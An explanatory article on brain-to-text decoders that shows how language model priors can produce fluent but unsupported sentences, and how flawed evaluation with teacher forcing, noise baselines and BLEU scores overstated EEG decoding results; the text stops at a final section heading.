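# Language model confabulation in brain-to-text decoders and the risk of false mind-reading

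## What does a brain-to-text decoder measure, and what does it add?

A brain-to-text decoder records a person's brain activity and turns the recording into written language. It is a type of neural decoder, which estimates from recorded brain activity what a person perceived, tried to say or imagined. Researchers build brain-to-text decoders to restore communication to people who have lost their speech through paralysis, and to study how the brain represents language. The field has grown quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) indexed 920 research reports and datasets going back to 2008, and 511 of them date from 2024 or later.

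Systems that produce whole sentences usually combine the brain recording with a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can generate text. The language model was trained on large collections of writing and contains no information about what the person being recorded has in mind. It helps because brain recordings are noisy, and a model of ordinary English can correct many of the resulting errors. But if the recording carries very little information, the language model can still produce a fluent sentence, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which words are based on the brain data.

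### What the recordings pick up

Neurons signal electrically, and recording methods differ mainly in how close they get to those signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the combined voltage of large populations of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields this activity produces. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It shows in fair detail where activity happened, but only roughly when, because the blood oxygen changes lag behind the neurons' activity. Implanted electrodes either lie on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or reach a millimetre or two into it, where they can detect nearby neurons firing.

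The table shows one set-up for each method, with sampling figures that Yang and colleagues collected from published speech and language studies.

| Method | Timing | Spatial detail | Practical demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | About 1,000 samples a second | 128 electrodes on the scalp | A cap with good electrode contact; eye and muscle activity interfere |
| MEG | 1,000 samples a second | 208 sensors around the head | Usually a magnetically shielded room; head movement interferes |
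| fMRI | One image every 2 seconds | Cubes 2.6 mm across, over much of the brain | A scanner, and a person who lies still in it |
| Surface electrodes (ECoG) | Fast, but dependent on how the analysis averages the signal | Contacts 1.33 mm apart in a dense array | Surgery |
| Electrodes within the cortex | 30,000 samples a second, summarised every 10 milliseconds | 256 electrodes in one small region | Surgery |

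The sampling rates of some of these methods make them seem more capable than they are. An EEG system takes a reading every millisecond, but the brain's response to a single event is small compared with everything else in the signal. *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024) explains that researchers therefore usually average over repeated presentations of a stimulus. They can't do this for a sentence that someone thinks only once.

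fMRI is too slow to image each word separately, since a speaker says several words between one image and the next. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, showed participants each sentence for four seconds, with a four-second gap before the next, to get a separate brain image for each sentence. Participants saw each passage three times.

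Implanted electrodes give the most direct signal, but only from the tissue around them. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four participants, who each had four or six arrays of 64 electrodes, most of them in the strip of cortex that controls movement. All four were clinical trial volunteers whose speech was severely impaired by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement.

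All of these methods may record more than brain activity. Eye movements during reading and facial movements during speech can affect the recordings, and Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which sound vibrations leaked into implanted electrodes. A decoder can score well by learning from these signals, which reflect the person's behaviour but reveal little about their thoughts.

### Five things a decoder might decode

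News reports about mind-reading tend to treat five different tasks as one. The tasks differ in what the person does and, more importantly for judging the output, in whether anyone can check it.

Much of the non-invasive research tests decoders on language that a person hears or reads. Success on this task means recovering words that came from outside the person. The experimenter chose those words and knows when each one was presented, so the decoder's output can be compared with a complete correct answer. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, tested an fMRI decoder this way on a story their participants heard.

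With typing, the correct answer is also known, because the keyboard logs every letter and its timing. Some of the relevant brain activity presumably comes from moving the fingers. Handwriting is a similar task. In *Neural Spelling*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG as people wrote the 26 letters of the alphabet, and trained their decoder on both the path of the writing and the identity of the letter.

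In attempted speech, a person with paralysis tries to say a sentence aloud, often with no intelligible result. In most tests, the sentence is shown on a screen, so the decoder's output can be checked against it. Free conversation has no script, so the system depends on the user to confirm or correct its output. This check is weaker but still useful, because the user knows what they meant and wants the message to be right.

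Deliberate inner speech means saying words silently on purpose. The prompt again supplies an expected answer, but nobody can hear whether the person complied. Some laboratories record muscle activity to rule out small mouth movements. For imagined stories, Tang and colleagues compared the decoder's text with a version that the participant told separately. Kunz and colleagues used cued sentences and decoded them in real time for three participants, with many errors. They also found that motor cortex activity during inner speech resembles activity during attempted speech but is weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech, so a device built for one may pick up some of the other. Part of the signal does differ between the two, and the same study found that decoders can learn to use this difference to tell them apart.

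When people worry about mind-reading, they usually mean the decoding of spontaneous thoughts and memories, for which there is no known correct answer. Nobody dictated the thought, and it left no sound or keystroke to compare with the decoder's output. Only the thinker can report it, and that later report is itself a memory that could change after the thinker sees the decoder's version. Some of the thought may never have been in words.

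Kunz and colleagues partly got around this by designing tasks in which they could guess what people would say to themselves. One participant memorised a row of three arrows before moving a joystick, without being told how to remember them. Activity in a speech area distinguished the sequences, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up". The activity did not distinguish between single arrows, or between line drawings she had to copy. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

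The researchers then tested something closer to free thought by asking participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quote, and comparing this with an instruction to clear the mind. The decoder produced more words in response to the verbal prompts, mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these represented what the participants had been thinking. This seems the right decision for other laboratories too, because readers would be tempted to believe a plausible phrase even with nothing to check it against.

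### From recording to sentence

Most of these systems turn sensor readings into text in the same broad stages. In the implanted system of Kunz and colleagues, software filters the voltage from each electrode, then counts how often it crosses a threshold and measures the signal's power in each slice of 10 or 20 milliseconds. This stage, called feature extraction, discards most of the raw recording and keeps a few numbers that track how strongly nearby neurons are firing. A neural network then maps those numbers onto phonemes, the sound units of speech, and a language model assembles the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of up to 125,000. Other systems produce letters or a numerical summary of meaning, for example, instead of phonemes.

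A decoder has to learn how brain activity maps to words from examples, which are recordings paired with the words that went with them. Brains and electrode positions differ from person to person, so researchers have usually collected new examples for each person. In the fMRI study by Tang and colleagues, each of the three participants listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre. Yang and colleagues describe later systems that reuse what they learned from other people and need less data from a new user, although performance often drops for someone the system has never seen. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, Doctrow's summary of the Tang study for the US National Institutes of Health, now seems to overstate this limit in concluding that such a decoder could work only for the person who had trained it.

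A decoder must also be tested on held-out data, meaning recordings that played no part in its training, because otherwise it may simply have memorised the answers. Pereira and colleagues trained their fMRI decoder on 170 words, tested it on ten others, and rotated the groups until every word had been tested. They then tested it on sentences about unrelated topics, and ran one of those experiments only after giving the finished decoder to their funder. The decoder produced a list of 300 numbers representing a meaning. They checked whether two such lists matched their own words better than each other's, which would happen half the time by chance. For single words, it happened 77 percent of the time. The decoder generated no text, so no language model could fill in what the scan had missed.

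Sentence decoders get that help from a language model. A simple language model counts how often words follow one another. A 5-gram model, for instance, predicts each word from the four before it. Large language models also predict each word, but from a much longer stretch of text. With either kind, the decoder combines how probable a sentence is without the recording (the prior) with how well the recording fits that sentence compared with others (the brain evidence).

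The counting experiment shows why the choice of language model matters. An ordinary model has learned that "four" tends to follow "three", so a rising series of numbers might have come from the model rather than the participant. Kunz and colleagues replaced it with one that contained only number words and chose each regardless of the words around it. The decoded numbers still rose, but not when they ran the same analysis on recordings of people silently saying unrelated sentences, so it is reasonable to attribute the pattern to the counting.

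### Confabulation, misreading and false thoughts

Confabulation, which many papers call hallucination, is fluent decoder output that the brain recording does not support. Jiang and colleagues show how a language model can produce it. They gave ChatGPT 4 a sentence whose spelling had been corrupted by letter-level noise and asked it to guess the original, which was about an imaginary civilisation with an advanced understanding of nature. The reply began "Time is the most precious thing in life" and continued in that style. It shared only one content word, "understanding", with the original.

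The garbled letters held more information than this. "Civilization" had become "jijifizmhiog", with six of the twelve letters correct and in the right place. The chatbot discarded this evidence and wrote a commonplace instead. Jiang and colleagues used the example to argue for training the language model on the errors their letter decoder makes, which should help the model use such fragments. To a reader who sees only the final text, however, the commonplace looks better than the garbled letters, although it contains less information about what the person wrote.

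An ordinary misreading depends on the recording, whereas pure confabulation could produce much the same sentence from a recording of a different thought. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) lists the words that a decoder ranked highest when people encountered the word "night". After "night" itself came "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". Most of these are misreadings, but someone who read "evening" would still have learned something. Both failures can occur in a single sentence, which may contain one word from the brain, one near miss and ten words of filler.

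A decoder can also transcribe a thought accurately and still describe something that never happened, because people imagine things, rehearse stories and misremember. In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) used fMRI and photographs of faces to test whether a classifier could detect what people had seen as well as what felt familiar to them. The classifier could tell whether a face felt familiar, often even when it was trained on other people's brains. But they found that among faces that felt equally familiar, its ability to tell which ones the person had seen before was "severely limited".

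Genuine recognition can still mislead. Rissman and Murphy point out that a picture of a gun, shown among other weapons, may stand out to a suspect who likes guns or has guessed which item the investigators care about. Better sensors would reduce misreadings and might leave less room for confabulation, but a sincere memory could still be false. Decoding a thought accurately would therefore not, by itself, establish what happened.

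Suppose a decoder prints "I left the bag by the river". The person may have been recalling a real bag or a scene from a film. They may have been thinking about a suitcase and a lake, or about something unrelated, such as lunch. The printed words would be the same in every case, so we need to establish how much of the sentence came from the person before asking whether it is true.

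## How can a weak brain signal become a fluent sentence?

Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the prior with the brain evidence by multiplication. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, apply it to brain decoding in this form:

P(S | R) is proportional to P(R | S) × P(S)

Here S is a sequence of words and R is the recorded brain response. P(S) is the prior, P(R | S) is the probability of recording R if the sentence was S, and P(S | R) is the probability that the sentence was S, given R.

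When there are only two candidate sentences, the odds between them after the recording equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recording is under one sentence than under the other. This ratio is the evidence from the brain. A recording with no information gives a ratio of 1 for every pair of sentences, so the prior alone determines the output, which is still good English.

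### The formula in a working device

Decoders in use adjust the rule. Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, describe a spelling device for a man whom a stroke had left paralysed and unable to speak intelligibly. He had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. To spell a message, he silently attempted one code word from the NATO alphabet every 2.5 seconds ("alpha" for a, and so on). A neural network, the classifier, turned each 2.5-second window of brain activity into a probability for each of the 26 letters. The device then scored every candidate sentence s:

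score(s) = C(s | X) × L(s)^α × |s|^β

C(s | X) is the product of the probabilities that the classifier gave to each letter of the sentence, given the windows of brain activity X. L(s) is the prior, which came from a 3-gram model that multiplies together the probability of each word given the two before it. |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and α and β are settings that the researchers chose.

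Strictly, Bayes' rule needs the probability of the brain activity given the letter, but the classifier gives the probability of the letter given the brain activity. The two are interchangeable only if every letter was equally common in the classifier's training data. Metzger and colleagues trained it partly on earlier spelling sessions, in which some letters must have been more common than others, so C may already include a little of the prior.

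The last term, |s|^β, partly offsets the language model's penalty on longer sentences. Each extra word multiplies L(s) by another number below one, whatever the sentence contains. If β were 2, the term would multiply a five-word candidate's score by 25 and a four-word candidate's by 16.

The exponent α sets how much the prior counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. Metzger and colleagues took the formula from speech recognition research and, like the researchers who devised it, assumed that the language model's prior was too strong. A correction might be necessary because the classifier and the language model are trained separately on different data, so a probability of 0.01 may not mean the same in both. Metzger and colleagues therefore tried different values of α and β on data from spelling sessions and kept those that worked best.

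### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone means "I left the bag by the river", and the decoder has narrowed the options to that sentence and "I left the bag by the door". The brain evidence favours the river 3 to 1. The language model's training text contains many more bags left by doors, so its prior favours the door 50 to 1. Dividing 50 by 3 gives odds of about 17 to 1 for the door, or a probability of 94 percent. The brain evidence favoured the right sentence but was too weak to outweigh the prior.

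Halving the prior's weight to 0.5 replaces 50 with its square root, about 7.1. The door sentence is still favored by 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70 percent. The true sentence becomes the more probable one only if the weight falls below about 0.28.

A weight that low would produce the wrong sentence in other cases. Suppose the person means the common sentence, but noise in the recording favours the wrong one 5 to 1. The decoder then picks the right sentence only if the prior's weight is above about 0.41, so no single weight works for both this case and the previous one.

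| Weight on the prior (α) | Person means the unusual sentence (brain evidence 3 to 1 for it, prior 50 to 1 against) | Person means the common sentence (brain evidence 5 to 1 against it, prior 50 to 1 for) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, by 17 to 1 | Right, by 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Wrong, by 2.4 to 1 | Right, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.25 | Right, by 1.1 to 1 | Wrong, by 1.9 to 1 |
| 0 | Right, by 3 to 1 | Wrong, by 5 to 1 |

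Tuning selects the weight that produces the fewest errors on the tuning sentences. If most of those sentences are ordinary, the selected weight will be fairly high, which will cause more errors when people say something unusual. The best weight also depends on how clear the recordings are. A weight that suited last month's signal may be too low if the signal has since deteriorated, and a user who changes the subject may need a lower one.

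The 94 percent holds only if there were just two candidates and both models' probabilities were sound, so it doesn't measure how far to trust the output. Once researchers tune α and β, the scores rank the candidates but are no longer probabilities in the ordinary sense.

More evidence would solve the problem. Four independent readings that each favour the river 3 to 1 together favour it 81 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the prior even at full weight. Someone using a spelling device can try a sentence again, but a passing thought can usually be read only once.

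### Correcting letters and sounds

The spelling device is an example of rescoring, the first of three common designs. The classifier proposes letters, and the language model helps to choose among the sentences those letters could spell. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the device keeps a short list of the best partial sentences, a method called beam search. At each step, it extends every entry with each letter that the classifier gave a probability above 0.001, both with and without a space after it. It discards any result that could not be part of a word in its 1,152-word vocabulary, scores the rest with the formula and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

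To finish, the man attempted to squeeze his right hand. The device then discarded sentences with incomplete words and multiplied the probability of each remaining sentence by its probability under DistilGPT-2, a second, larger language model with its own weight. So the vocabulary, the 3-gram model and DistilGPT-2 each added prior knowledge of English.

Without this help, taking the most likely letter from each window gave a median character error rate of 35.1 percent, and almost none of the words came out right. The full system reduced the character error rate to 6.13 percent and the word error rate to 10.53 percent. With the vocabulary but no language model, the device turned "Do not do that again" into "Do no tooth at again". Ignoring spaces, the two sentences differ only in the sixth letter, but that one error changed three words. Adding the language model corrected it.

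The same correction could also introduce an error. If the classifier assigns about 4 percent probability to each of the 26 letters, they all pass the threshold, and the classifier's term is the same for every sentence of that length. The language model then determines the words. In practice, some letters are usually clear and limit what can go in the unclear positions between them, so confabulation in this design tends to be local. Timing also helps because each window supplies one letter, and 139 of the 150 test sentences came out with the right number of letters. Systems that decode phonemes from continuous speech work in much the same way, but they have no fixed rhythm that indicates how many sounds to expect.

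A vocabulary is a stricter kind of prior because it gives every word outside it a probability of zero, which no brain evidence can overcome, however clear. When the man answered questions in his own words, he tried to use a word outside the vocabulary in six of 39 trials. Metzger and colleagues left these trials out of their main conversational result, a character error rate of 14.8 percent. Including the affected blocks raised it only to 15.7 percent. They suspected that conversation went worse than copying partly because he used fragments such as "going out", which the language models did not represent well. He could at least nod to show whether a sentence was the one he had meant.

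### When the prior comes from the test itself

A prior can be much narrower than ordinary English. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded a 43-year-old woman who had 256 electrodes on the surface of her brain while doctors located the source of her epilepsy. She could speak normally, and she read aloud from a screen. The decoder estimated which of 394 Mandarin syllables she was saying and estimated the tone separately. Without a language model, it got 71.2 percent of the syllables right in offline tests on single characters.

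A language model has more ambiguity to resolve in Mandarin than in English. More than 20 characters can share one syllable and tone, including those for "family", "plus" and "good", so even a decoder that identifies the sound perfectly may not identify the word. Qian and colleagues chose the characters with a 3-gram model trained on the experiment's predefined set of sentences. In the real-time test, the woman read five fixed sentences six times each. The language model raised the share of correct characters from 61.5 to 73.1 percent. These figures correspond to 16 and 19 characters out of 26, so the gain may have been about three characters in each run through the sentences.

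The extreme case of a narrow prior is a decoder that only has to pick one of five equally likely sentences. That choice takes about 2.3 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Identifying a single syllable out of 394 takes about 8.6 bits. With a short enough list, a decoder can therefore print a whole sentence correctly from less information than it would need to recognise one syllable. Qian and colleagues' 3-gram model restricted the decoder less than a list would, and the modest gain from using it suggests that the output depended mostly on the brain recording.

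The result with the language model is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new sentence. If the woman had said something outside the set, the model would have pushed the output towards phrases from its training, and the reader would have seen a familiar sentence instead of an obvious error. In that session, the system also used a microphone to detect when each syllable began, so some of its information did not come from the brain. The researchers later built a detector that used brain signals instead.

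A closed set is appropriate when the user is choosing from it. The woman also used the system to control a robotic arm with commands of one to three characters, and a command outside the list would have been useless to her. But it is a mistake to interpret a closed-set decoder's output as if the person could have said anything.

### Generating sentences and testing them against the scan

Rescoring needs a recording fast and detailed enough to pick out letters or sounds. fMRI is too slow for this, so Tang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from text to brain activity. They used a language model to generate candidate text and an encoding model to predict the brain activity each candidate would produce, then compared those predictions with the scan.

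Antonello and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, explain the method in detail. The encoding model comes first. Participants listen to many hours of stories, and the researchers run the same words through a language model and take the numbers from one of its middle layers, which represent the text's meaning in context. Linear regression then learns how these numbers relate to activity in each small cube of the brain. Given any new text S, the encoding model can now predict a scan, R̂(S). Decoding proceeds as follows:

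1. A language model (GPT-1, in this case) takes each of the best word sequences so far and proposes likely continuations.
2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended sequence should produce.
3. The decoder compares each prediction with the real scan and calculates P(R | S).
4. It keeps the best sequences and goes back to the first step, until it reaches the end of the recording.

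Step 3 assumes that the scan equals the prediction plus random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The match score, apart from a constant, is then:

log P(R | S) = −½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − R̂(S))

R − R̂(S) is the list of differences between the real and predicted activity, and the formula in effect squares them and adds them up. The matrix Σ describes how noisy each part of the brain image is and which parts tend to have related errors, so a mismatch in a noisy area counts less than one in a reliable area. The researchers estimate Σ from the encoding model's errors on stories it did not learn from.

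Confabulation enters at the first step, when a language model writes the candidates. Because it writes all of them, the output will be fluent whatever the scan contains. The encoding model can only choose among these candidates, so if none is close to what the person heard, it picks the least bad. In *Language Generation from Brain Recordings*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) make this their main objection to the design. They argue that it assumes a language model can produce accurate candidates without any information about what the person has in mind.

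The error can then lead to more errors, because the words kept from one round are the context for the next, and the model proposes words that fit them. Tang and colleagues' transcripts often read as connected stories even after they have departed from the one the participant was hearing. The search always keeps its best candidates, so it always produces some text.

When a scan contains no information, the prior in the spelling device pushes the output towards the most probable sentence. In this design, the match scores differ only by chance, so noise determines which of the language model's many possible outputs the decoder selects. The result may be quite specific and still have no connection with the person's thoughts.

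Antonello and colleagues tried to reduce the arbitrary part. They trained up to 50 versions of the encoding model, leaving a different story out of the training data each time, and used each version to decode the same scan. They then ran a second search for the text closest in meaning to all the results, which tends to remove details that appear in only one result and keep themes that recur. Combining this method with a larger language model inside the encoding model raised the decoded text's similarity to the true story from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations above that of text GPT-1 wrote without the scan.

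They concluded that the prior implied by beam search may not suit this kind of decoding, and that better priors might help more than better estimates of the brain evidence. A weakness of their method is that all the versions take their proposals from GPT-1, so a theme might recur because GPT-1 tends to produce it. Agreement among the versions is weaker support than agreement among independent decoders would be.

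### Feeding brain features to a language model

Ye and colleagues used a third design, in which the language model receives the brain data directly. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. The researchers trained a small network to convert fMRI data into lists of the same size, placed these alongside the embeddings of the preceding text, and had Meta's Llama-2 write the continuation. They did not retrain Llama-2, which kept the amount of brain data needed for training manageable.

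This replaces the separate terms of the earlier formulas with a single probability, that of the next word given the brain features and the words before it. The researchers have no weight like α for reducing the prior's influence, and they can't read off how much the brain features and the prior each contributed. To find out, they have to change the input and see how the output changes.

Ye and colleagues did this with three sets of brain recordings. In each test, the model received the true text up to that moment and had to produce the next few words, usually three to ten. The researchers compared the full system with Llama-2 given only the text, and with a version that received shuffled brain recordings, so that each scan was paired with the wrong words. The table shows each system's BLEU-1 score, which is roughly the share of the output's words that also occur in the true text.

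| Recordings | Text only | Text and mismatched scan | Text and matching scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style passages, 5 people | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.333 |
| Spoken stories, 8 people | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Narratives collection, 28 people | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.138 |

Adding the matching scan improved the score in every case. But about nine-tenths of the improvement for the Wikipedia-style passages also appeared when the scan belonged to different words. The share was about three-quarters for the Narratives collection and two-fifths for the spoken stories. Ye and colleagues explain that even the mismatched version learns the style of the texts in the collection. The brain input was therefore also storing a prior about the text. Someone who compared only the scores without a scan and with the matching scan would wrongly attribute all of the improvement to the brain signal.

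The difference between the last two columns is small, but it comes from the brain. When 202 people compared 3,000 pairs of outputs for the spoken stories, they judged the output generated with the matching scan closer in meaning 48.4 percent of the time and the one generated with the mismatched scan 39.2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they could not tell.

The scan helped slightly more when the true words were ones to which Llama-2 had given low probability. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because brain evidence adds little when the prior is already right. The correlations were weak, though, between 0.08 and 0.15. When the researchers removed the preceding text, the output became much less similar to the true words. Decoding a user's private thought would be hard for the same reason, since there would be no true text to start the model off.

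In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025) tested the brain features without using a language model to generate text. They ranked about 1,700 passages by how well each matched the features that Ye and colleagues' system had produced for four people. The right passage was among the top ten 1.6 percent of the time. The paper gives chance as 0.05 percent, but ten passages picked at random from 1,700 would include the right one about 0.6 percent of the time, so the features did a little under three times as well as chance. Ye and colleagues had not trained the features for this task, so the test may underestimate them.

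### Posterior collapse

In the third design, training can remove the brain's contribution. During training, the language model usually receives the correct preceding words and predicts the next one, a procedure called teacher forcing. Training adjusts the system to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the word. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct word.

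Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the preceding words alone give the right answer a probability of 0.30, and that making full use of the brain recording would raise this to 0.33. The loss would fall only from 1.20 to 1.11. Finding a pattern in noisy brain data is difficult, and the system can often reduce the loss more by learning which phrases are common in the training texts. The part that reads the brain data may then produce much the same output for every recording, leaving the language model to generate text effectively without it.

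Researchers call this posterior collapse, a term from work on variational autoencoders, which are generative models that compress each input into a hidden summary. The posterior is the model's estimate of that summary once it has the input. When the posterior collapses, the estimate is the same for every input and no better than the prior, the model's estimate before it has any input. *Learning Interpretable Representations Leads to Semantically Faithful EEG-to-Text Generation* (Liu, Shen and Liu, 2025) identifies posterior collapse as the root cause of hallucination in EEG-to-text systems. The paper links it to two symptoms in an earlier decoder, which wrote plausible sentences from random noise and fell back on openings such as "He was" when it no longer received the correct preceding words.

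A badly chosen prior weight is much easier to correct than a collapse. In the river example, the decoder had useful brain evidence but gave it too little weight, so lowering α would have helped. After a collapse, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every pair of sentences, so changing α would affect how strongly the decoder favours common phrases but would not recover any information about the person.

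Liu and colleagues built a system called GLIM to prevent the collapse. They trained and tested it on separate parts of a collection of more than 22,000 EEG recordings of people reading sentences. They added a second loss, called a contrastive loss, which trains the system to make its numerical summary of each recording closer to the sentence the person read than to the other sentences in the same training batch. A system that ignores the EEG and gives every recording the same summary can only guess which sentence matches, so it does poorly on this loss. They also gave each sentence several paraphrases as acceptable targets, so that the system would aim for the main point instead of the exact words.

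The contrastive loss seems to be the main reason GLIM's output depended on the EEG. With it, GLIM's summaries could be matched to the right sentence out of 24 in 8.2 percent of cases, against 4.2 percent by chance. Without it, the rate was 4.1 percent, and the text scored almost the same on random noise as on EEG. The system still wrote sentences without the loss, and their grammar would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues report frequent hallucinations and repeated sentence patterns even in the full system's output.

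Along with the EEG, GLIM received labels for the reading task, the dataset and the person. The full system correctly identified whether a sentence came from a film review or a Wikipedia biography 93 percent of the time. A version that Liu and colleagues trained and tested without the labels was right 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They argue that the labels help the system adjust to differences in brain activity between tasks and people. That may be so, but one of the two reading tasks used only the Wikipedia sentences, so its label alone was enough to identify their source.

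*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) proposes that EEG carries a compressed version of a sentence's meaning, and that decoders should aim for keywords instead of the full wording. Its system matches the EEG to words from a fixed list, and a large language model then builds a sentence around them. Keywords are a more realistic target for such a noisy signal, but the language model supplies everything between them, including who did what to whom and whether it happened at all. From "bag" and "river", it could write that someone left a bag by the river, found one there or never went near the river. Developers could print the keywords next to the sentence to show readers how little of it came from the EEG.

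## How do researchers find out that a decoder is ignoring the brain?

A decoder that ignores the recording can still write fluent text and score well on standard tests. EEG researchers learned this largely from one system. In *Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-to-Text Decoding and Zero-Shot Sentiment Classification*, Wang and Ji (2022) tried to decode EEG into unrestricted English. Earlier systems chose from a few hundred words, while theirs had a vocabulary of 50,265 words and word fragments.

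Wang and Ji used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker recorded which word each person was looking at, so they could cut the EEG into one piece per word. A neural network converted the pieces into embeddings and passed them to BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The best version was trained on data from 30 readers and scored 40.1 percent on BLEU-1, so about four in ten of the words it wrote also appeared in the sentence the person had read. None of the test sentences had appeared in the training data.

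Some outputs seemed to support the score. For a sentence about a comedian born in San Juan, Puerto Rico, the model produced "New Francisco, Puerto Rico", and Wang and Ji pointed out that Puerto Rico was not in the training sentences. For a sentence about the chemist Adolf Otto Reinhold Windaus, it produced "rian Hitler,hardt", which they counted as the right kind of name, though for the wrong person.

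*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler explanation for both. Wang and Ji had used teacher forcing when they tested the model as well as when they trained it. The model therefore made a series of separate guesses, each based on the true text up to that point, and never had to write a sentence on its own.

This explains the odd fragments. The model guessed "New" after "in", perhaps as the start of New York, "Francisco" after "San", and "Rico" after "Puerto". BART splits some words into pieces, so it probably guessed "rian" after "Ad", "Hitler" after "Adolf", and "hardt" after "Rein". A language model could make all of these guesses from the true preceding words without any EEG, but it could not do so for someone using a communication device, because nobody else would know the true text.

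### Replacing the EEG with random numbers

Jo and colleagues measured how much the EEG had contributed. They trained the BART system once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested each version on both. They ran all four combinations with and without teacher forcing. The table shows the results for the mix of reading tasks that had given Wang and Ji their best score.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, teacher forcing | BLEU-1, no teacher forcing | Word error rate, teacher forcing | Word error rate, no teacher forcing |
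|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 41.2% | 11.6% | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| EEG | Noise | 41.2% | 11.3% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| Noise | EEG | 41.6% | 11.8% | 74.8% | 100.9% |
| Noise | Noise | 41.6% | 11.8% | 74.8% | 101.1% |

The version of the decoder that never received EEG did as well as the version that received it throughout. Without teacher forcing, the word error rate was about 100 percent, which means correcting the output would take about as many changes as there were words in the true sentence.

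One example shows why the teacher-forced output had looked convincing. A reviewer had written "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one". The output of Wang and Ji's model included the word "bad", which they took as a sign that the model had captured the meaning of the misspelled "monsterous". With teacher forcing, Jo and colleagues' noise-trained version produced exactly the same garbled sentence as the EEG-trained version, including the word "bad". Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

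Jo and colleagues repeated the tests with two other language models, PEGASUS and T5. T5 may have learned something from the EEG, but very little if so. Without teacher forcing, the version trained on EEG scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise, with both mixes of reading tasks. But a version trained and tested on noise scored within about a point of that EEG score, and the published tables include no error margins.

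Others have found the same pattern. The peer-reviewed *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) reports that many EEG-to-text models do at least as well on noise as on EEG. A project report from HKHLR, a German high-performance computing centre, describes a replication in which earlier sentence-level results reappeared only with teacher forcing.

### How a wrong sentence gets a good score

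Researchers devised BLEU to grade machine translation. BLEU-1 counts the single words that match the correct text, called the reference, while BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 also count matching runs of up to two, three and four words, respectively. A penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GLIM, the system that Liu and colleagues built to prevent posterior collapse. The person had read "He also was awarded the Presidential Medal of Freedom", and GLIM wrote "He was also a member of the Royal Family". Five of the nine words in GLIM's sentence ("he", "was", "also", "of" and "the") are in the sentence the person read, so it scores 55.6 percent on BLEU-1, although it is about something else.

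Suppose a decoder had instead produced "The president gave him a medal". This is nearly correct, but only "the" and "medal" match, which is two words out of six, or 33 percent. The penalty for a short output lowers the BLEU score to 20 percent, far below the score of the false sentence.

BERTScore penalizes different wording less. It uses the language model BERT to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities, so a synonym gets credit. But unrelated English text also scores quite high. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) found that words picked at random from a story's vocabulary scored 0.77 out of 1, while their best decoder scored 0.81.

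A decoder's score also depends on which reference sentences its output is compared with. GLIM's published score counted matches with paraphrases of the true sentence as well as the sentence itself. Wang and colleagues found that many paraphrases began with "He was" or "The movie", so a decoder can score higher by opening its sentences that way. When they scored GLIM's output against the original sentences alone, its BLEU-1 fell from 26.3 to 7.8 percent. One paraphrase described a Democrat who governed California from 1939 to 1943 as the state's first African-American governor, a confabulation with no basis in the original sentence.

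Wang and colleagues compared three systems. When only the original sentences were used as references, Wang and Ji's model without teacher forcing had the highest BLEU-1 score, 11.9 percent, even though it produced the same sentence for every recording.

### Do papers still publish teacher-forced scores?

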